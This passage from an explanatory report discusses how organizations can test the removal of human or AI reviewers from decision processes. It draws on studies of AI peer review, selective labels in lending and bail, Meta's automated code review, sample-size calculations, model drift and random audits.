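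Newer models do better but still trail people on this measure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that human reviewers at ICLR 2026 scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones on average, while GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 papers from the same conference that had received both human and AI-written reviews. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, AI scores did so 71% of the time, and the two combined 88%. This suggests that AI reviews add something to human ones. However, the people who made the final decisions could read all these reviews, so the figures measure influence and agreement as well as accuracy.

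A large randomized experiment found that letting reviewers use AI had almost no effect on scores or acceptance, but the use it tested was much milder. At ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to limited AI use by reviewers, and randomly moved 1,686 of them to a policy that banned it. The rest stayed under a permissive policy, which let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

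In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in ways the policy forbade. The experiment therefore compared two policies, not reviews with and without AI.

Its results are also compatible with the earlier estimate from ICLR. A 0.14-point increase on a ten-point scale equals about 0.08 points on ICML's six-point scale. Since the policy changed only some reviewers' behaviour, the expected difference between the two groups would be even smaller. In 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, the difference was 0.002 (confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), so a small effect could have gone undetected.

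### Asking people fewer questions about each paper

If reviewers have limited time, they could concentrate on the questions that AI answers badly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided a review into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and experimental design. An AI assessed all ten, and a statistical model used its assessments and human judgments of a few aspects to predict the average score human reviewers gave the paper under review.

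Under their rule, a human judgment of an aspect is worth requesting if it varies in ways the AI's assessment doesn't predict and that variation matters for the final score. A large gap between human and AI scores isn't enough. If an AI rates every paper's clarity exactly two points too high, the organization can subtract two points without asking a reviewer.

The test used 3,408 papers from ICLR 2019 and 2021. The rule consistently selected the same three aspects: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Predictions that combined GPT-5-mini's assessments of all ten aspects with human judgments of these three missed the actual score by 0.475 points on average. The average error was 0.481 with human judgments of all ten aspects and no AI, and about 0.70 with the AI's assessments alone. When GPT-5-mini made the decisions directly, it recommended accepting 96.4%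 of the papers the conference had rejected.

These results are probably optimistic because the human judgments came from the same reviews as the scores. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten human judgments added to the AI's assessments.

The study didn't measure time saved, so the result doesn't mean that a journal could cut its reviewers' work by 70%. The researchers used AI to extract the human judgments from complete reviews, written by people who were supposed to have read the whole paper. A reviewer asked only about originality would still have to read much of it. The study also used human scores as the standard, so it can't show whether the method would repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

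A rule based on past scores can also leave out questions that rarely come up but matter greatly when they do. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide in advance which questions a person must always answer. In their data, always including ethics added one human judgment per paper and hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions.

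## How can an organization test a removal before relying on it?

Before removing a reviewer, an organization needs to know how often its process makes each kind of mistake, but its records usually contain only part of that information. A lender learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which named this difficulty, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Past decisions therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

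When an organization learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts, a problem known as selective labels, it can't count its false rejections. It also can't directly calculate its false acceptance rate, because a lender, for example, can count its bad loans but not the bad applicants it turned away.

The online lender Monedo once approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans to people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. The two groups can't come from exactly the same pool of applicants, because the lender's other records would give an overall rate of only 58% even if every refused applicant had defaulted. Still, judging a process only by the cases it accepted can make it look better than it is. The EU's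 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be wrong.

An organization can use its old records to test a stricter process but not a more lenient one, because it doesn't know how the proposals it refused would have turned out. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When an AI would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the records showed whether the borrower had repaid. When the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no outcome to check. Removing a serial reviewer needs new evidence because it makes the process more lenient. An organization can test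 the removal of a parallel reviewer on its old records, because this makes the process stricter and the records show how the proposals it would lose turned out.

Lenient reviewers' records can supply some of the missing outcomes. If cases reach reviewers roughly at random, the most lenient reviewer will have approved many proposals that a stricter colleague would have refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences between reviewers to compare algorithms with human decision-makers.

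### Why agreement and few complaints are not enough

Reviewer agreement and complaint rates are easy to track, but neither measures errors. Reviewers who make the same mistake agree with each other, and people complain only if they know about a decision and have a reason to object. In Michigan, most wrongful fraud findings were not appealed.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what an organization could learn from each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data. In their example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers for a conference. Human experts read every paper that at least one AI reviewer nominates, and no human reads the rest. The AI reviewers nominate 200 papers, and the experts accept 120. The example counts a paper as acceptable if an expert would accept it, so it leaves aside the experts' mistakes.

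| Evidence | Share of all acceptable papers that the AI reviewers found |
|---|---|
| How often the AI reviewers agree | Could be anything |
| The experts' verdicts on the 200 nominated papers | 13% to 100% |
| The same verdicts, plus which AI nominated each paper | 13% to 44%, under an assumption about shared mistakes |

The 13% figure applies if all 800 unread papers were acceptable, in which case the AI reviewers found only 120 of 920 acceptable papers. The experts' 60% acceptance rate doesn't rule this out.

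The upper limit of 44% comes from a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The first reviewer found 6 of the 36 papers that the second found, or one in six. If it also found at most one in six of the papers that the second missed, then the 30 it found mean that the second missed at least 180. Both reviewers missed at least 150 of those.

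This estimate assumes that the reviewers are *positively dependent*, meaning that when one of them finds an acceptable paper, another is at least as likely to find that paper as it is to find other acceptable papers. The evidence that AI reviewers share mistakes makes this plausible, but the assumption could fail if each AI specialized in a different subject. Even if it holds, 150 is only a minimum, because all three AIs may always miss certain kinds of acceptable papers.

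Without assumptions about the AIs, the only way to estimate how many acceptable papers they missed is to have someone read papers they rejected. Chang and Zhang calculate that a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The sample size needed doesn't grow with the number of AI reviewers. The conference could instead buy a fourth AI, but if it resembled the other three, it would find at most 30 more acceptable papers.

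### A test in five steps

An organization can start with tests that put nobody at risk and change real decisions only at the end.

An organization can first run the reduced process alongside the full one, without acting on the reduced process's decisions, and list the cases that the two would decide differently. In the earlier example of two serial reviewers, the second rejected 168 of 1,000 proposals that the first had approved. Removing the second reviewer would change only those 168 decisions, so experts can examine just those. However, a parallel run can't show how the remaining reviewer would behave alone, because that person knows that the full process still makes the decisions.

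The second step is to give both processes cases with known answers, including some without errors, as Zubeldia and colleagues did when they tested AI reviewers on papers with and without planted errors. The test should cover the whole procedure, not just each reviewer. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two ways of choosing an AI reviewer to check an analyst's answers. On a test of general knowledge, choosing the reviewer that led to the most accurate final answers gave results 2.94 percentage points better than choosing the reviewer that was most accurate on its own. The choice of method made no difference on a second task, which involved numerical reports.

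The third step is to use the same cases to estimate the correlation between reviewers' votes, separately for good and bad proposals, as the removal rule requires. Pooling the two would be misleading. On an even mix of good and bad proposals, two reviewers who each approve 80% of the good ones (g = 0.8) and 25% of the bad ones (b = 0.25) would show a correlation of about 0.30 even if they err independently, because both are usually right. Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. If each of two reviewers approves 50 of 200 bad proposals and both approve 25 of them, the estimated correlation is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.48.

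Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the fourth step is to audit a random sample of real decisions, both acceptances and rejections. The auditors should judge each case without knowing the original decision. An expert can audit a rejected paper by reading it. An expert who reviews a rejected loan application may repeat the original mistake, and the only sure test is to lend the money and see whether the borrower repays it.

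A small first audit can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 650 LinkedIn records that a language model had labelled. The model's misses outnumbered its false positives by an estimated 21 to one, so the next round of checking focused on records it hadn't flagged. An organization that audited only flagged cases would have overlooked most of the errors.

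The fifth step is to remove the layer for randomly chosen cases. Random assignment largely solves the selective labels problem, because the reviewed and unreviewed groups should contain about the same mix of good and bad proposals. The table shows what an organization would observe if it tried this with the reviewers from the earlier example.

| | Two serial reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
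| Proposals submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proposals accepted | 467 | 635 |
| Accepted proposals that turn out bad | 19 | 75 |
| Accepted proposals that turn out good | 448 | 560 |

The organization still doesn't know how many good proposals either process rejects, but it can see that the two processes differ by 112 good proposals and 56 bad ones, which is enough to decide between them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for a general class of trials. The two groups of proposals must start out alike, so the organization should assign each proposal to a process after its author has submitted it. It must also wait long enough to see which accepted proposals were bad.

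Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations didn't change the judges' error rate. The algorithm never decided cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance. The range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, partly because it recommended cash bail too often.

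### Removing review in stages

Companies often expand a removal gradually instead of randomizing it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some code changes without human review. For one group of AI-written changes, each kind of task must first go 60 days without causing a production incident (a failure in a live system), with few reverts and few human rejections. Meta caps the number of changes per day, allows riskier changes only for tasks with a good record, permanently blocks some tasks, and can pause the automation after an incident.

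By the time of the study, RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that a model has already rated as low-risk, and those changes would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too, so these figures don't show that removing human review was harmless. A second Meta system lets authors review their own changes with AI help. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) acknowledges that engineers opted in and that the rollout wasn't randomized, so the study doesn't estimate the system's effect on quality.

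Meta could fix this weakness with little extra work by sending a random sample of the eligible changes, say a tenth, to human reviewers. It could then compare equally low-risk changes with and without human review.

### How many cases are enough?

Large effects are easy to detect and small ones are not. *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups* gives the standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂. With the usual settings, which give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, it comes close to

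n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of cases in each group. The full formula gives these sizes:

| Change in the false acceptance rate | Bad proposals needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 6.25% to 25% | 58 |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,320 |
| From 1% to 1.5% | 7,750 |
| From 0.1% to 0.15% | 78,400 |

In a live trial, nobody knows which rejected proposals were bad, so the organization has to count accepted bad proposals as a share of everything submitted. If a tenth of proposals are bad, a rise in the false acceptance rate from 1% to 1.5% means that accepted bad proposals go from 0.1% to 0.15% of all proposals. Each group needs about 78,400 proposals to detect that change. A company with 1,000 code changes a month would have to run the trial for 13 years.

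An organization needs far fewer cases if it judges the same ones with and without the second reviewer. In a serial process, about 1,600 known bad proposals in total are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5%, because the two results differ only where the second reviewer overrules the first. The drawback is that the first reviewer may behave differently when truly alone.

A test with no failures can also give false comfort. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons who report no complications in n operations that the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and the approximation holds when n is above 30. Similarly, a kind of code change that has gone 300 merges without an incident could still cause about one incident per 100 merges.

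Most tests will therefore miss rare disasters. Suppose that removing a reviewer causes one disaster in every 10,000 proposals, and that each disaster does as much harm as 50,000 false rejections. The average harm per proposal equals that of 5 false rejections, about ten times the harm from all the ordinary errors in the earlier single-reviewer example. Yet a trial of 1,000 proposals has a 90% chance of including no disaster, which would make the removal look safe. To address this risk, an organization has to plant severe errors and work out which proposals could cause a disaster. Meta's system, for instance, excludes human-written changes to code that falls under financial-reporting law, whatever their risk score.

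### When a test result expires

A test result applies only to the AI model, the stream of proposals and the group of people tested, and any of them can change. The model may change without the organization's knowledge. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested language models that decided whether to invest in start-ups, and repeated the test a year later. Of the four models in the first test, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini was using. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own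 computers avoids unannounced changes by a provider.

Upgrading an AI reviewer can make it much stricter or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), five version updates shifted how severely AI models graded essays by between 19 and 133 points, and not all in the same direction. The largest shift equaled two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and counting how many decisions change. Somebody should look at the changed decisions, though some may be improvements.

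Even an unchanged AI can become less accurate if the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift* and lists changes in users' behaviour and in the organization's own policies among its causes. Authors may also adapt on purpose, for example by running the organization's AI reviewer on each draft and revising it until it passes. A trial that assigned proposals to a review process after submission would not have detected this, because the proposals' authors didn't know which process they would face.

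Human reviewers also change with experience, so a pilot of a few weeks could miss a decline in checking that takes months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise, though improvements in the AI's code might.

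An organization should therefore repeat its tests when the model, the proposals or the reviewers' workload changes, not only on fixed dates. Facchini also recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, so that users can tell when a test result no longer applies.

### Can random audits replace a review layer?

Random audits are much better at measuring errors than at stopping them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring software, reports that checking a random 5% of decisions found 6% of the candidates whom the software had harmed, while checking the 5% with the highest scores on a measure of bias found 55%. Some audits should still be random, because a targeted audit finds only the kind of error that its designers expected. Bodkin and colleagues add that random audits let an organization follow trends over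 time.

A reviewer may stop three-quarters of bad proposals, whereas auditing 5% of decisions directly catches only about 5% of the errors. Audits can make up the difference only if errors share a cause that the organization can fix after seeing one example. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of cases have a fault, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If one case in a hundred has a fault, 17 audits have only a 16% chance, and a 99% chance requires 459 audits.

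Random audits can replace a full review layer where faults are frequent or systematic, each error does little harm, and the organization can correct past decisions once it finds the cause. A few dozen properly investigated cases would have revealed a rule like Michigan's averaging of wages. But wrongly accused people would still have had to wait for the audit and the correction, so an agency relying on audits would need to delay collecting money until it had the results. Where a single error can do lasting harm, as when a change exposes customers' data, the organization needs a check before the decision takes effect.
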